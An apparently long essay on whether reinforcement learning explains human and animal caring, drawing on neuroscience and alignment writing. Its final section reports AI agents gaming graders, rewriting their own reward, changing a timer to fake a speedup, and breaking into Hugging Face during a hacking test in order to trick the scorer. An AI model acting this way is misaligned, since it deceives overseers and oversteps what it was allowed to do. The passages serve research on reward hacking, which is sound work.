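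The volunteers learned from the images, and the brain's reward circuits responded to them much as they did to points. The label alone determined whether an image counted as a success. If a volunteer expected to succeed half the time, an image would produce a prediction error of 0.5 if it was the goal and −0.5 if it was the other one. Activity in the prefrontal cortex also seemed to help give the images their value, which would mean that the part of the brain Gao calls "you" was helping to determine what the reward system rewarded.

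People learn less efficiently from goals like this than from points. *Human hacks and bugs in the recruitment of reward systems* tested three possible reasons and found evidence for all of them. People sometimes forget to treat the image as a goal, holding a new image in mind uses up working memory, and they may not care much about a goal that someone has just given them. Heroin affects the reward system whether or not the user keeps a goal in mind or cares about it.

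Goals also influence what seems to be a response to reward. In most choice experiments, volunteers try to pick the best option, so the most rewarding option is also the one that fits their goal. *Goal congruency dominates reward value* (Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav, 2019) separated the two by sometimes asking volunteers to pick the worst option. How well an option fitted the goal mattered more than its reward value for both choices and brain activity. But the study also found separate signals of expected reward, so goals had not simply replaced reward.

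### Reward as progress

Some researchers think that goals generate a large part of human reward. Juechems and Summerfield (2019), in *Where does value come from?*, begin with what they call the reward paradox. A video game awards points, but the natural world has no equivalent. The brain receives the taste of an apple or the warmth of an embrace as a sensation and has to work out what it is worth.

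They propose that people learn set points for things like professional status and financial security, in addition to the innate ones for food and water. As in Keramati and Gutkin's model, an event's reward is how much closer it brings a person to her set points.

Suppose a law student is 3 units short of her career goal and 4 units short of her friendship goal. Her straight-line distance d from these goals is √(3² + 4²) = 5. An evening with friends that adds 1 unit of friendship reduces d to about 4.24, for a reward of 0.76. An evening of study that adds 1 unit to her career reduces d only to about 4.47, for a reward of 0.53. She gets more reward from seeing her friends because she is further behind on friendship.

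Juechems and his colleagues tested a version of this idea with volunteers who managed a virtual zoo. Their earnings depended on the number of lions or the number of elephants, whichever was smaller, so a zoo with two lions and six elephants earned 2. Activity in one part of the prefrontal cortex reflected how far a choice corrected the imbalance, regardless of the total number of animals. Juechems and Summerfield call this evidence preliminary, partly because the animals were ultimately worth money. They also accept that people do some things simply for enjoyment, such as eating more dessert when full.

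Under this definition, the student could also get a reward by changing her goals. If she stopped caring about friendship, d would drop from 5 to 3 and she would get a reward of 2, the same as if she had made all the friends she wanted. People sometimes feel relieved when they give up an ambition, but most don't abandon their goals whenever it would bring relief. A model in which goals change would have to measure the distances before and after the change against the same goals, or include something that makes people keep their goals.

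If Juechems and Summerfield are right, the trained part of the brain determines part of its own reward function. This undermines Gao's separation of "you" from the reward system. It weakens his explanation of refusal less, because that explanation requires only that learning happens after the experience.

### What trained the goals?

Juechems and Summerfield acknowledge that their proposal may be circular. In standard RL, people choose goals for the reward they expect, but in their proposal the reward depends on the goals. They suggest that people adopt some goals as means to simpler ones and pick up others from friends and advertising, but admit that they don't know how people set goals.

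In *Evidentialism about Reward*, de Font-Reaulx (2026) rejects the goal-based view because of the same problem. Acquiring a new ultimate goal looks like a kind of learning, and learning needs a target. If that target is another acquired goal, then learning it also needed a target, and so on without end.

The regress stops if all reward comes from innate triggers such as food, sex and injury. This view preserves Gao's distinction between a simple trainer and a clever trainee. De Font-Reaulx objects that love and science would then be mere means to innate rewards, and that the best life would consist of pressing a button. Both objections assume that people aim at their reward signal, which Gao, Turner and Byrnes deny. On their view, innate rewards could have trained a scientist to love her work for its own sake.

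This answer can also account for the abstract images. In the prediction-error rule, a higher estimate of future reward, V(next), raises δ, as a higher r does. The goal image might therefore be only a sign that a reward is coming, such as the satisfaction of doing well or the researchers' approval, rather than a reward itself. The brain responds similarly to images and to points, but that doesn't rule this out, because points also have value only for what they represent.

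Another possibility is that innate set points train a child's first goals, which then create rewards of their own. In that case, the regress would end in infancy, and Gao's picture would describe a baby better than an adult, because an adult's own goals would have created some of the rewards that train her.

De Font-Reaulx's own theory is that reward signals are evidence about a basic value that the mind aims for. He compares them to signals from the retina, which help a person judge how far away an object is but are not what her judgement is about. On this theory, the reward system supplies evidence, and the person decides how far to trust it. She can also revise her estimate of value by thinking. Someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it has 600 calories, even before taking a bite.

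On this view, a rational agent would disregard a signal that it knew a drug had produced, as people learn to disregard an optical illusion. But unwilling addicts often act on a craving even when they know a drug produced it, whereas people rarely act on an illusion once they recognize it.

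## Does human caring need a mechanism that only humans have?

Gao claims that ordinary RL can explain why people care about things other than their own reward, without a learning algorithm found only in humans. One case to explain is a woman who wants to give up heroin for her son's sake and might go hungry so that he could eat. Her caring seems to have little in common with wanting a warm roll.

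### An argument from economy

Gao's argument has three premises:

- An ordinary RL algorithm can produce a policy that pursues things in the world other than reward.
- The human brain contains such an algorithm, and a person's desires belong to the policy it has trained.
- People care about things in the world.

Gao concludes that we don't need to assume a further, unknown algorithm to explain human caring. If known mechanisms can explain it, caring gives us no reason to suspect a special algorithm, although people may still have one.

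The argument would fail if someone found such an algorithm or identified a feature of human caring that ordinary RL can't produce. The second premise is also open to doubt, because the evidence that reward trains the brain is good for the striatum but much weaker elsewhere. When Gao published the argument, Turner replied that he agreed with it and had never assumed a special algorithm.

The third premise covers much more than love or kindness. An agent that collects raspberries cares about something in the world, and so does a swindler who wants his neighbour's savings. Even if the argument is sound, it doesn't explain why so many people care about each other's welfare.

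### What could be special?

A "special mechanism" could be any of three things, and they have different implications for a mother's love.

| What is special | What it would mean for a mother |
|---|---|
| The learning procedure | Reward changes her desires by a rule that other animals' brains don't use |
| The contents of the reward function | Her genes make some things about her baby rewarding, such as his smell or his laugh |
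| Machinery outside reward learning | Something other than reward makes her care, such as an instinctive reaction or the ideas of her culture |

Gao denies only that people have a special learning procedure. He could accept that the human reward function is unusual in what it rewards, since the same update rule works whatever produces the reward. But he says little about what it rewards, and his list of what determines whether an agent wireheads doesn't mention which events bring reward.

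### From a smile to a friend

Turner and Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, have tried to explain in more detail how ordinary learning could produce caring. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, gives their example of a person who sees a friend smile. The smile activates her reward system, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. Over time she develops what Turner and Pope call a "friendship-shard", an influence on her decisions that becomes active when the friend is nearby.

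This explains why she would want to meet her friend again and tell more jokes. Caring about the friend's happiness is something more, but the learning rule can favour that too. Suppose each smile brings a reward of 1, and each idea in her mind has its own value. These values add up to a prediction, as in the example of the candy and the brain signal. Suppose also that three kinds of occasion keep recurring.

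| Occasion | Ideas in mind | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| She tells a joke and her friend is happy | Joke, friend's happiness | 1 |
| She tells a joke while her friend is grieving | Joke | 0 |
| She helps her friend move house and her friend is happy | Help, friend's happiness | 1 |

After one round at a learning rate of 0.2, her friend's happiness has a value of 0.36, and jokes and help have 0.16 each. After many rounds, her friend's happiness approaches 1 and the other two approach 0, because these are the only values that predict all three outcomes. She now values her friend's happiness for its own sake and treats jokes and help as ways to make her friend happy.

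The result depends on happiness and smiles going together. If the friend sometimes smiles while miserable, and those smiles bring reward too, then the idea of a smile predicts reward better than the idea of happiness does, and the value shifts to the smile. Someone trained this way would be satisfied with a friend who hid her troubles well. But most people are upset to learn that a friend has done this, so their reward probably depends on what they believe about the friend as well as what they see.

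Some experimental evidence suggests that reward can teach people to care. The University of Southern California's Dornsife college describes a study in *Psychological Science* that linked another person's joy to participants' own rewards. Participants began to care more about that person, and the effect lasted after the rewards stopped. The effect was subtle and observed in a laboratory, and the participants had presumably cared about other people all their lives. The study therefore shows that reward can direct an existing capacity to care towards someone new, but not where that capacity came from.

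### Human caring as evidence

Turner and Pope also argue that anyone studying how a mind could come to care about something should start with people. Some people do care about others, so some chain of causes must have produced that caring. We have no such guarantee for a hypothetical mind, because its design might not work.

They distinguish this chain of causes from an evolutionary explanation. The fact that evolution favoured kindness may explain why a mechanism exists, but it doesn't explain how the mechanism works during a person's life. The genome can't contain a description of a particular friend or child, so some kind of learning must determine whom a person loves.

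Critics replied that human kindness may depend on people having roughly equal power. A person who had always been able to crush any opponent might never have learned to care about anyone, and people often treat farm animals badly. One critic suggested that healthy people support rules protecting the sick partly because they may fall ill themselves. These rules then also protect people who could never offer anything in return.

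Defenders of Turner and Pope pointed to parents, who have almost total power over their babies, and to people who give up meat for the sake of animals. Both examples show that people can care about others much weaker than themselves. But parental love is a poor example of what learning can do by itself, because natural selection would have favored a special built-in reward most strongly there.

### Why would a smile be rewarding?

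Turner and Pope's example begins with a smile that already brings reward. A smile might become rewarding through learning, as the light did for the monkeys that received juice. A baby's mother smiles and then feeds him, and later his friends smile and then share their toys.

However, if seeing someone is valuable only because of the rewards that follow, that value should fade when the rewards stop. Suppose an old friend becomes too ill to offer conversation or help. If visits bring no reward and the learning rate is 0.2, then after ten visits the value of seeing her falls to about a tenth of its original level. Many people keep visiting far longer than that, which suggests that something about the visits themselves is still rewarding.

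Millidge proposed another source of empathy in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023). The brain has only a few basic kinds of reward and has to learn which of its many perceptions predict them. A friend burning their hand looks and sounds much like burning your own, so a system that has learned to predict pain reacts to both. On this view, basic empathy is a side effect of how mammalian brains learn and didn't have to evolve for its social benefits. Millidge thinks evolution has often reduced it, for instance by letting people withhold it from rivals and outsiders.

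Byrnes disagrees in *Against empathy-by-default*. He notes that people can have different opinions about tofu and feta, even though the two look alike. A person who sees her friend's burn and feels no pain in her own hand gets a prediction error, and after enough of these her brain should learn to tell her friend's burns from her own. Empathy of this kind would then fade, just as the value of visiting an ill friend would.

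One reply in the discussion of Millidge's proposal was that people do become less sensitive to others' distress when they see a lot of it. Another was that the brain may have a mechanism that produces a real reward or punishment when the empathic response occurs. That would stop empathy from fading, but it would also be a special feature of the reward function, which is close to what Byrnes believes.

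### Byrnes's social drives

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes traces compassion, friendship, spite and the sense of fairness to innate drives in the hypothalamus and brainstem. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he divides the rewards from one proposed circuit into four kinds, based on whether a person sees someone else as a friend or an enemy and whether that other person is thinking about her.

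| | The other person is not thinking about her | The other person is thinking about her |
|---|---|---|
| Friend, or someone she admires | Sympathy: his happiness feels good and his suffering feels bad | Approval: his good opinion feels good and his bad opinion feels bad |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude: his suffering feels good | Provocation: picking a fight with him feels good |

Sympathy has to work even when a friend is out of sight. Byrnes compares this to knowing that a large spider is in the room. He thinks the brain sends a punishment signal when a person believes the spider is there, even if she can't see it. Otherwise, she could solve the problem by closing her eyes. In the same way, the news that a friend abroad is ill can be painful in itself. This would explain why people care more about a friend's real condition than about her smile, though it requires the reward function to use what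 the trained part of the brain has learned.

Sympathy doesn't always make people kind. Someone who finds another person's suffering unpleasant can get relief by helping, but also by looking away, deciding that the person isn't really suffering, or starting to see them as an enemy. Byrnes finds it easy to explain why people avoid the suffering in these other ways, and harder to explain why they don't always do so. He suggests that part of the reason is approval, because people enjoy imagining that others admire their compassion. He also says that anxiety can keep a person's attention on the sufferer, and that love is a separate drive.

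A reader of *Social drives 2* (2025) said she felt awful when her partner felt awful but never had any impulse to help. Byrnes replied that a visitor to a park might pick up a single piece of litter, but would go to another part of the park if someone had emptied a whole skip onto the grass. Similarly, someone who feels another person's distress too strongly may help less than someone who feels it mildly.

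Byrnes's four rewards account for a wide range of behaviour, but the theory has many adjustable parts. Sympathy can be strong or weak, a friend can become an enemy, and a person can avoid thinking about someone at all. A theory this flexible could explain almost any mixture of kindness and cruelty after the fact. Byrnes accepts that his proposal is speculative and that, as far as he knows, nobody has identified the groups of neurons that would distinguish friends from enemies.

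### Neurons that make mice parental

Researchers have identified neurons for one kind of social behaviour, care of the young. Virgin male mice usually attack pups, while fathers and most females look after them. In *Galanin neurons in the medial preoptic area govern parental behaviour*, Wu, Autry and colleagues (2014) studied a group of neurons at the front of the hypothalamus that were active when mice of either sex cared for pups. Killing these neurons severely impaired parental care in both sexes. Virgin males stopped attacking pups and groomed them instead when the researchers activated the neurons with light.

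*Functional circuit architecture underlying parental behaviour* (Kohl, Babayan and colleagues, 2018) found that these neurons fall into groups with different connections. Activating the connection to one part of the midbrain made mice groom pups. Activating the connection to the VTA, which contains many dopamine neurons, made mice more willing to cross a barrier to reach pups. Activating a third connection made them less interested in other adults.

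If the genome makes pups rewarding, we would expect the connection to the VTA. Other evidence suggests that pups are rewarding. William Wilsoncroft (1969) taught female rats to press a bar for food, and after they had given birth he replaced the food with pups that slid down a chute. One mother was still pressing the bar and carrying pups to her nest when he ended the session after three hours and 684 pups.

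The reward a mother rat gets from her pups seems to change on a schedule. Mattson and colleagues (2001) let mother rats choose between a chamber they associated with pups and one they associated with cocaine. Most preferred the pup chamber eight days after giving birth, but by the sixteenth day, when the pups needed less care, most preferred the cocaine chamber. We would not expect an ordinary learned value to drop on such a schedule, so the mothers' reward function probably changed along with their hormones.

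However, the males that groomed pups as soon as the light came on had not learned to do so through reward. The neurons triggered the behaviour directly. Parental care in mice therefore seems to involve both special contents of the reward function and mechanisms outside reward learning. Researchers can't repeat these experiments in people, and human parents do much that mice don't, but it would be surprising if humans had lost the whole system as they evolved.

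### People who care less

If social drives produce caring, people with weak drives should care less, even if they learn well from other rewards. Byrnes describes sociopaths this way, and suggests that many of them have unusually low physical arousal, which weakens the rewards they get from sympathy and approval. He uses this to explain an observation by the psychologist Martha Stout, who considers appeals for pity a warning sign of sociopathy. Most people find it uncomfortable to seem pitiful, but someone who gets little reward from approval can freely seek pity to manipulate others.

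Psychologists use the related term "psychopathy" for a combination of callousness, shallow emotion and antisocial behaviour. Meffert and colleagues (2013) scanned the brains of 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other people while they watched films of hands caressing, hitting or rejecting each other. Brain areas that respond when a person experiences such touch themselves responded less in the offenders. When the researchers asked everyone to try to feel what the people in the films felt, the difference became much smaller. The offenders seemed able to share other people's feelings but less inclined to do it spontaneously, which fits a difference in motivation better than a missing ability.

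Psychopathy also affects learning that doesn't involve other people. Newman and Kosson (1986) gave offenders a game in which responding to some numbers won money and responding to others lost it. Psychopathic offenders made more losing responses than other offenders when the game included both wins and losses, but not when it included only losses. They may therefore differ in how they learn from reward and punishment in general, so their lack of concern for others is not clear evidence of a weak social drive.

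Twin studies can show whether genes contribute to these differences. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of those that vary between people. A rough estimate of heritability, the share of the differences between people that comes from genetic differences, is

h² = 2(r_identical − r_fraternal)

where each r is the correlation between twins on some trait. If identical twins correlate at 0.7 and fraternal twins at 0.4, heritability is about 0.6.

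*Evidence for substantial genetic risk for psychopathy in 7-year-olds* (Viding, Blair and colleagues, 2005) analysed teachers' ratings of 3,687 pairs of British twins. Genetic differences accounted for about two-thirds of the difference between extremely callous children and the rest, and the home environment that twins share had no detectable effect. Antisocial behaviour was also much more heritable in callous children than in other antisocial children.

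Byrnes cites such findings as a reason to attribute differences in personality mainly to the strength of innate drives. The findings fit his view, but genes could also affect personality through arousal, attention or how fast a child learns. As Byrnes points out, genes can also work through experience. A child who gets little pleasure from company may have fewer friends and so learn less about friendship. Heritability also measures only what makes people differ, so a trait can be innate without being heritable in this sense. For example, nearly everyone's genes give them two legs, but most differences in the number of legs come from accidents and disease.

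An adoption study suggests that innate differences and ordinary rewards both affect caring. Hyde, Waller and colleagues followed 561 adopted children in *Heritable and nonheritable pathways to early callous-unemotional behaviors* (2016). Toddlers whose biological mothers had a history of severe antisocial behaviour tended to be more callous, although these mothers had little or no contact with them. Toddlers whose adoptive mothers gave them more praise and encouragement tended to be less callous, and the link with the biological mother's behaviour was weaker in these families. The researchers didn't assign the praise at random, and it may be easier to praise an affectionate toddler. Still, the results roughly fit the idea that children begin with different reward functions and then learn from how people treat them.

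### Love of children and fear of death

Christiano's objection that reward alone doesn't explain why people fear death or want their children to succeed also applies to caring. He thought a more limited theory, in which RL is one of several processes, was much more solid. He also thought it would be surprising if evolution, which selected whole minds for fitness, had produced one that worked by RL alone.

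Byrnes replied that nothing people call an RL agent works by RL alone. A program that plans might include a model of the world trained by prediction, a procedure that calculates reward, and parts that move information between different kinds of memory, and programmers would still call it an RL agent. He thinks the genome also specifies many brain circuits in detail, such as those that regulate the heart, because a baby that had to learn to control its heartbeat would die.

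This reply makes the phrase "RL agent" easier to defend but less informative. If a brain can have any number of other parts and still count as an RL agent, then people could be RL agents whether love for a child comes from reward or from one of those parts. Christiano and Byrnes may disagree mainly about how much reward explains, and neither could settle that by checking what programmers call their code.

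In one of Christiano's hard cases, a mother buys life insurance that will pay out only after she dies, so the payment can never reward her. But if her learned desires include her son's future, she can judge the plan by those desires now. On Byrnes's account, imagining her son safe may also be rewarding in itself. RL can therefore explain her decision, provided that something first made her son's welfare matter to her.

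People can't learn to fear death by dying, but a built-in reward function can punish some of the things that come before death, such as pain and suffocation. *Fear and panic in humans with bilateral amygdala damage* (Feinstein and colleagues, 2013) describes three patients with damage to both amygdalae, one of whom was known for showing almost no fear of snakes, spiders or horror films. All three panicked when they inhaled air with a high concentration of carbon dioxide, which signals suffocation. Evidently the brain can respond to signs of suffocation with panic even without the amygdala, which is important for many other fears.

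This doesn't explain why someone would mind dying peacefully in her sleep. But a person with desires about the future has a reason to avoid any kind of death, since it would prevent her from satisfying almost all of those desires. She has the same kind of reason to avoid an electrode that would change her goals. This explains why people avoid death better than it explains the dread some people feel about a death they know they can't prevent, so Christiano's example still has some force.

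### What culture adds

Millidge gives culture and language a much larger role than Gao does. He thinks human values are mostly concepts that people learn from the language and behaviour around them. A child hears adults call some actions fair and others cruel, and her brain forms ideas of fairness and cruelty because they help her predict what people will say and do. This predictive learning doesn't require reward.

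The ideas can then affect what she does in two ways. She can plan by asking what a good person would do, much as she could predict what a character in a story would do. Her cortex can also send signals that make the reward system treat fairness as rewarding, so she gradually forms habits of acting fairly. Millidge thinks these influences are strongest when basic needs are easy to meet, because hunger and danger then determine fewer of a person's choices. He describes the whole account as speculative and expects many of its details to be wrong.

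Language helps explain why a person can care about famine victims she will never meet or about people who haven't been born. These people could not have trained her concern by smiling at her. But the basic willingness to help appears early, when children can say very little. In *Altruistic helping in human infants and young chimpanzees*, Warneken and Tomasello (2006) had an adult drop a clothes peg and fail to reach it, or try to put magazines in a closed cupboard. Of 24 toddlers aged 18 months, 22 helped at least once, although they had already had a year and a half of social experience.

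Some philosophers and psychologists think that people need dedicated psychological mechanisms to learn social rules. *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes a "norm system", a set of mechanisms for learning the rules of one's community, following them and punishing people who break them. If people have such a system, they may follow a rule simply because it is a rule, without any reward.

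*The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have acted as reward and punishment since early in human history, and that this helps pass on norms. Byrnes's approval drive would work similarly. His example is 13-year-olds, who copy the tastes of 17-year-olds they admire and ignore those of 40-year-olds. This selectiveness is easier to explain if children want the approval of particular people than if they absorb the rules around them.

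Punishment is harder to explain through approval. A reader of *Social drives 2* pointed out that punishing a liar wins approval only if people already see punishment as a sign of valuing honesty, which nobody could have learned before anyone punished liars. Byrnes answered that punishment could begin with ordinary conflict. For example, a girl who wants pizza gets angry with her sister for demanding sushi, and everyone learns that people get angry about things they care about. Someone who admires an honest friend can then show that she shares his values by getting angry with liars. Byrnes admits that he hasn't worked out in detail how the first sister comes to see the other as an enemy, but his answer suggests how people might enforce norms without a dedicated norm system.

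Another experiment with toddlers is hard to explain with the simplest reward theory. In *Extrinsic rewards undermine altruistic tendencies in 20-month-olds* (2008), Warneken and Tomasello gave some toddlers a toy each time they helped. When the toys stopped, these children helped less than children who had never received anything. Suppose helping brings a natural reward of 0.5 and the toy adds 1. The learned value of helping rises towards 1.5 while the toys last, then falls back towards 0.5 but never below it. The theory therefore predicts that the children who had received toys would help at least as much as the others. The toys may have led the children to see helping as something one does for a toy. An RL agent with a good model of the world could learn this too, but the explanation would depend as much on the model as on the reward.

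### Caring in other animals

If a mechanism for caring exists only in humans, other animals should lack whatever it produces. But other animals also care for their young, and some form lasting bonds as adults. Prairie voles, small rodents from North America, usually form long-term pairs, while the closely related meadow voles usually don't.

The difference seems to involve a reward system that both species share. Gingrich and colleagues (2000) found that female prairie voles did not form a preference for their mate when a drug blocked one type of dopamine receptor in the nucleus accumbens. In *Enhanced partner preference in a promiscuous species by manipulating the expression of a single gene*, Lim, Wang and colleagues (2004) used a virus to give male meadow voles more receptors for the hormone vasopressin in a region near the nucleus accumbens that is also involved in reward. The males then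 spent more time with their partner than with a stranger. The change made an existing system respond more strongly to a companion, without giving the voles a new way to learn.

Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used gene editing to produce prairie voles without working receptors for oxytocin, a hormone that many researchers had long thought the voles needed to form bonds. These voles still formed pairs and raised young. Other systems may have compensated for the missing receptors as the animals developed.

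A bond with a mate could exist without concern for the mate's feelings. In *Empathy and pro-social behavior in rats*, Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason (2011) tested whether rats would help a companion in distress. For an hour a day over 12 days, they shut one rat in a narrow tube with a door that opened only from the outside and left its cagemate free in the surrounding box. Of 30 free rats, 23 learned to open the door. Only 5 of 40 did so when the tube was empty or held a toy rat, or when the other rat was not trapped. When a second tube held chocolate chips, the free rats usually opened both tubes and left some chocolate for their companion.

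Silberberg and colleagues (2014) argued in *Desire for social contact, not empathy, may explain "rescue" behavior in rats* that free rats may have released trapped rats because they wanted company. In one version of the original experiment, the free rats still opened the door when the trapped rat escaped into a separate box. But in Silberberg's experiment, rats that had never been able to join the companion they released did not learn to release it. The rats in the original experiment might have kept up a habit they had learned when opening the door brought company.

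Later work suggests that the free rat helps partly because it is distressed itself. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues (2016) found that rats given midazolam, a drug that reduces anxiety, mostly failed to free a companion. They still opened the tube for chocolate, so the drug hadn't made them too sleepy or clumsy to do it. This fits Byrnes's idea that another's suffering is itself unpleasant, but a rat might also open the door just to stop an upsetting noise.

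Rescue behaviour can be poor evidence of empathy. *Ants, Cataglyphis cursor, use precisely directed rescue behavior* (Nowbahari and colleagues, 2009) describes ants that dug away sand and bit through a nylon thread to free a trapped nestmate, but did not do this for ants from other colonies. Hardly anyone would conclude that the ants felt sorry for their nestmates, and similar behaviour in rats need not have the same cause as a person's decision to help a friend.

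Learning affects which animals a rat will help. In *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience* (2014), Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues reported that white rats freed strangers of their own strain but not strangers of a black-and-white strain. After living with one black-and-white rat for two weeks, they freed strangers of that strain as well. White rats raised from birth with black-and-white rats freed black-and-white strangers but not white ones. The rats evidently learned who counted as a companion, much as Turner and Pope suppose people do, rather than inheriting a rule to help their own kind.

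Chimpanzees are closer to humans in both ancestry and behaviour. In Warneken and Tomasello's first experiment, three young chimpanzees also handed a familiar person objects she was reaching for, but they didn't help reliably with more complicated problems, such as the closed cupboard. They may have been less able to understand what the person was trying to do, rather than less willing to help.

### A different answer for each meaning

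Explaining this evidence doesn't require a learning procedure found only in humans. The dopamine system that helps bond a prairie vole to its mate has a close counterpart in people, and the best evidence for the prediction-error rule comes from other animals. Researchers can't examine human neurons as closely, so they could have missed a procedure unique to humans, but nothing about human caring currently gives them reason to look for one.

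Caring on the human scale very probably needs a reward function with some built-in social rewards. An agent that got reward only from food, warmth and safety might value other people as long as they were useful, but it would have little reason to sit with a dying friend. Most of these social rewards are unlikely to be unique to humans, since rodents find pups and companions rewarding too. The best candidate for a reward that only humans have is Byrnes's approval drive, because people care so much about how they appear to others, including people who aren't present. But other social animals might have a simpler version, and nobody can compare species directly until someone finds the neurons involved.

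People differ most clearly from other animals in mechanisms outside reward learning. No other species has a language in which it can describe a famine on another continent or argue that strangers deserve the same concern as family. Language and culture let people care about a much wider range of others, but toddlers who can barely speak already help others. A human-only capacity therefore seems necessary for some kinds of caring, such as concern for future generations, but not for a parent's devotion to a child.

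## Do artificial agents trained by reward come to want the reward?

Gao holds that the same factors determine whether people and artificial agents wirehead: how powerful the RL algorithm is, how easy wireheading is, and which kinds of policy the learning process favours. Researchers can train copies of the same artificial agent with different reward functions, which nobody can do with a child. They can then put the trained agents in situations where things that always occurred together during training no longer do.

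### A coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play the video game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the team moved the coin to random places after training, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

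The agent still avoided the obstacles, so it had kept its skills and was using them to pursue something that used to coincide with the reward. To identify that goal, the team built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. An agent that wanted to reach the wall should have stopped there. This agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right.

The agent also had a learned value function, which gave its highest estimates just before the wall, with no noticeable difference when a coin was visible. A single reward had therefore produced a policy aimed at moving right and a value function that rated being near the wall most highly. Even this small agent didn't have a single set of desires, though Gao treats the trained part of the brain as having one.

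In another game, the agent earned reward only by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless. The agent behaved much like a miser who first valued money for what it could buy.

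Some of these aims were easy to correct. CoinRun agents became much more likely to go for the coin when it was placed randomly in 2 per cent of the training levels. An agent that always ran to the end would have missed at most 2 per cent of the coins in training, so even a small loss of reward can change what an agent pursues. This supports Christiano's objection that an aim survives only if it matches reward almost perfectly.

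But a maze experiment by the same team suggests the opposite. The agent had learned to head for the top right corner, where it always found cheese. When the team scattered the cheese over a region around the corner, the agent kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large. In CoinRun, by contrast, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough to teach an agent to find them anywhere. How much reward an agent can lose before its aim changes seems to depend on the task.

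These agents chose their moves based on the picture on the screen, and they couldn't interfere with the program that calculated their reward. The experiments show that reward doesn't determine what an agent will pursue, but not what an agent would do if it knew about the reward.

### Agents that have read about reward

Language models do contain information about reward. A company first trains a model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, a stage called pretraining. It then uses RL to make the model better at tasks such as programming. A grader, usually another program, scores each attempt, for instance by running tests on the model's code.

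Turner's early argument that reward-seeking is unlikely assumed that an agent learns to value other things before it has any idea of reward. In *2025-era "reward hacking" does not show that reward is the optimization target*, he accepts that this assumption fails for pretrained models, which can think about reward from the start of RL, so RL can strengthen the thought. He adds that models have read many stories in which clever AI systems seek reward, and may imitate them. Models also follow instructions well, so someone could tell one to put reward first.

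This is the case from the earlier example of the child and the candy in which the idea of reward is there from the start and ends up with half the credit.

There is some evidence that RL builds on ideas a model learned in pretraining. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* describes language models that learned to get through a maze whose contents had no particular meaning. The researchers isolated the patterns of internal activity that went with reward and with punishment. The two patterns were nearly opposite, and they matched an estimate, already present before RL, of how well or badly the model was doing relative to its goals. Adding the punishment pattern during unrelated tasks made the models refuse more often, express more uncertainty and describe themselves negatively.

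An estimate that things are going well is much closer to a child's idea of a nice feeling than to a theory about dopamine neurons. Children probably have that idea early too, so the difference pretraining makes between language models and people may be smaller than Turner's account suggests.

### Cheating on the task

Turner distinguishes between gaming a specification and seeking reward for its own sake. A model that writes code to pass the tests without doing the job is gaming the specification, and its goal may be only to pass the tests. People usually call this "reward hacking", which makes it sound as if the model's goal were the reward.

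In an early experiment at Anthropic, the company that makes the language model Claude, Denison and colleagues (2024) rewarded models for increasingly serious forms of cheating, beginning with flattery. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* reports that when the models then had an opportunity to change their own reward, they took it in well under 1 per cent of about 33,000 trials. Turner counts this low rate as evidence for his view. The result is also evidence that the behaviour can appear without direct training, and RL could make a rare behaviour common if it earned more reward.

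MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied models that learned to cheat on programming tasks taken from Anthropic's real training process. The models then behaved worse in situations unrelated to programming. When the researchers told a model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but the bad behaviour spread less to other situations. The same reward for the same action therefore had different effects, depending on what the model had been led to think the action meant. The toddlers who helped less after receiving toys may also have been responding to what they thought the reward meant.

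Reward can also have broad effects when the model doesn't cheat. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans rewarded a model for its payoff in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which betraying a cooperative partner brings a higher payoff in the short run. The model learned to betray its partner and then made more selfish choices in other games.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risk, read the agents' written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the reason agents gave most often for joining the attack was to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could trick it.

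An agent that wanted reward would be interested in the scorer, but so would an agent that wanted to succeed and defined success as whatever the scorer accepted. One commenter on Turner's reassessment thinks the second description fits models like OpenAI's o3. In his view, o3 wants to "solve the task", but its idea of a solution is closer to what earns reward than to what people intended. He doubts that o3 would short-circuit its own reward if it could.

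It can be hard to distinguish tampering with a reward function from feeding it false input. Another commenter mentions a model that was supposed to make a program run faster but changed the timer instead. A third commenter compares the timer to a camera, which gives the reward function information without being part of it. In Gao's terms, the model fed its reward function a false input, although changing the timer looks like tampering with reward.

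### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model whose goal is to please its grader behaves the same as one whose goal is to help its user, as long as the grader rewards helpfulness. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguished the two by changing what models believed.

They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and training manuals, about what the grader and the user each preferred. In one set the grader favoured one style of code and users favoured the opposite style, and in the other set the preferences were reversed. They trained one copy of a model on each set and compared how often the two copies used the style:

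grader gap = rate when the grader wants the style − rate when the user wants it

If the copies use the style 80 per cent and 30 per cent of the time, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed users would have a negative gap. The test gives the grader and users conflicting preferences because a model that learned only what the grader wanted might assume that users wanted the same thing.

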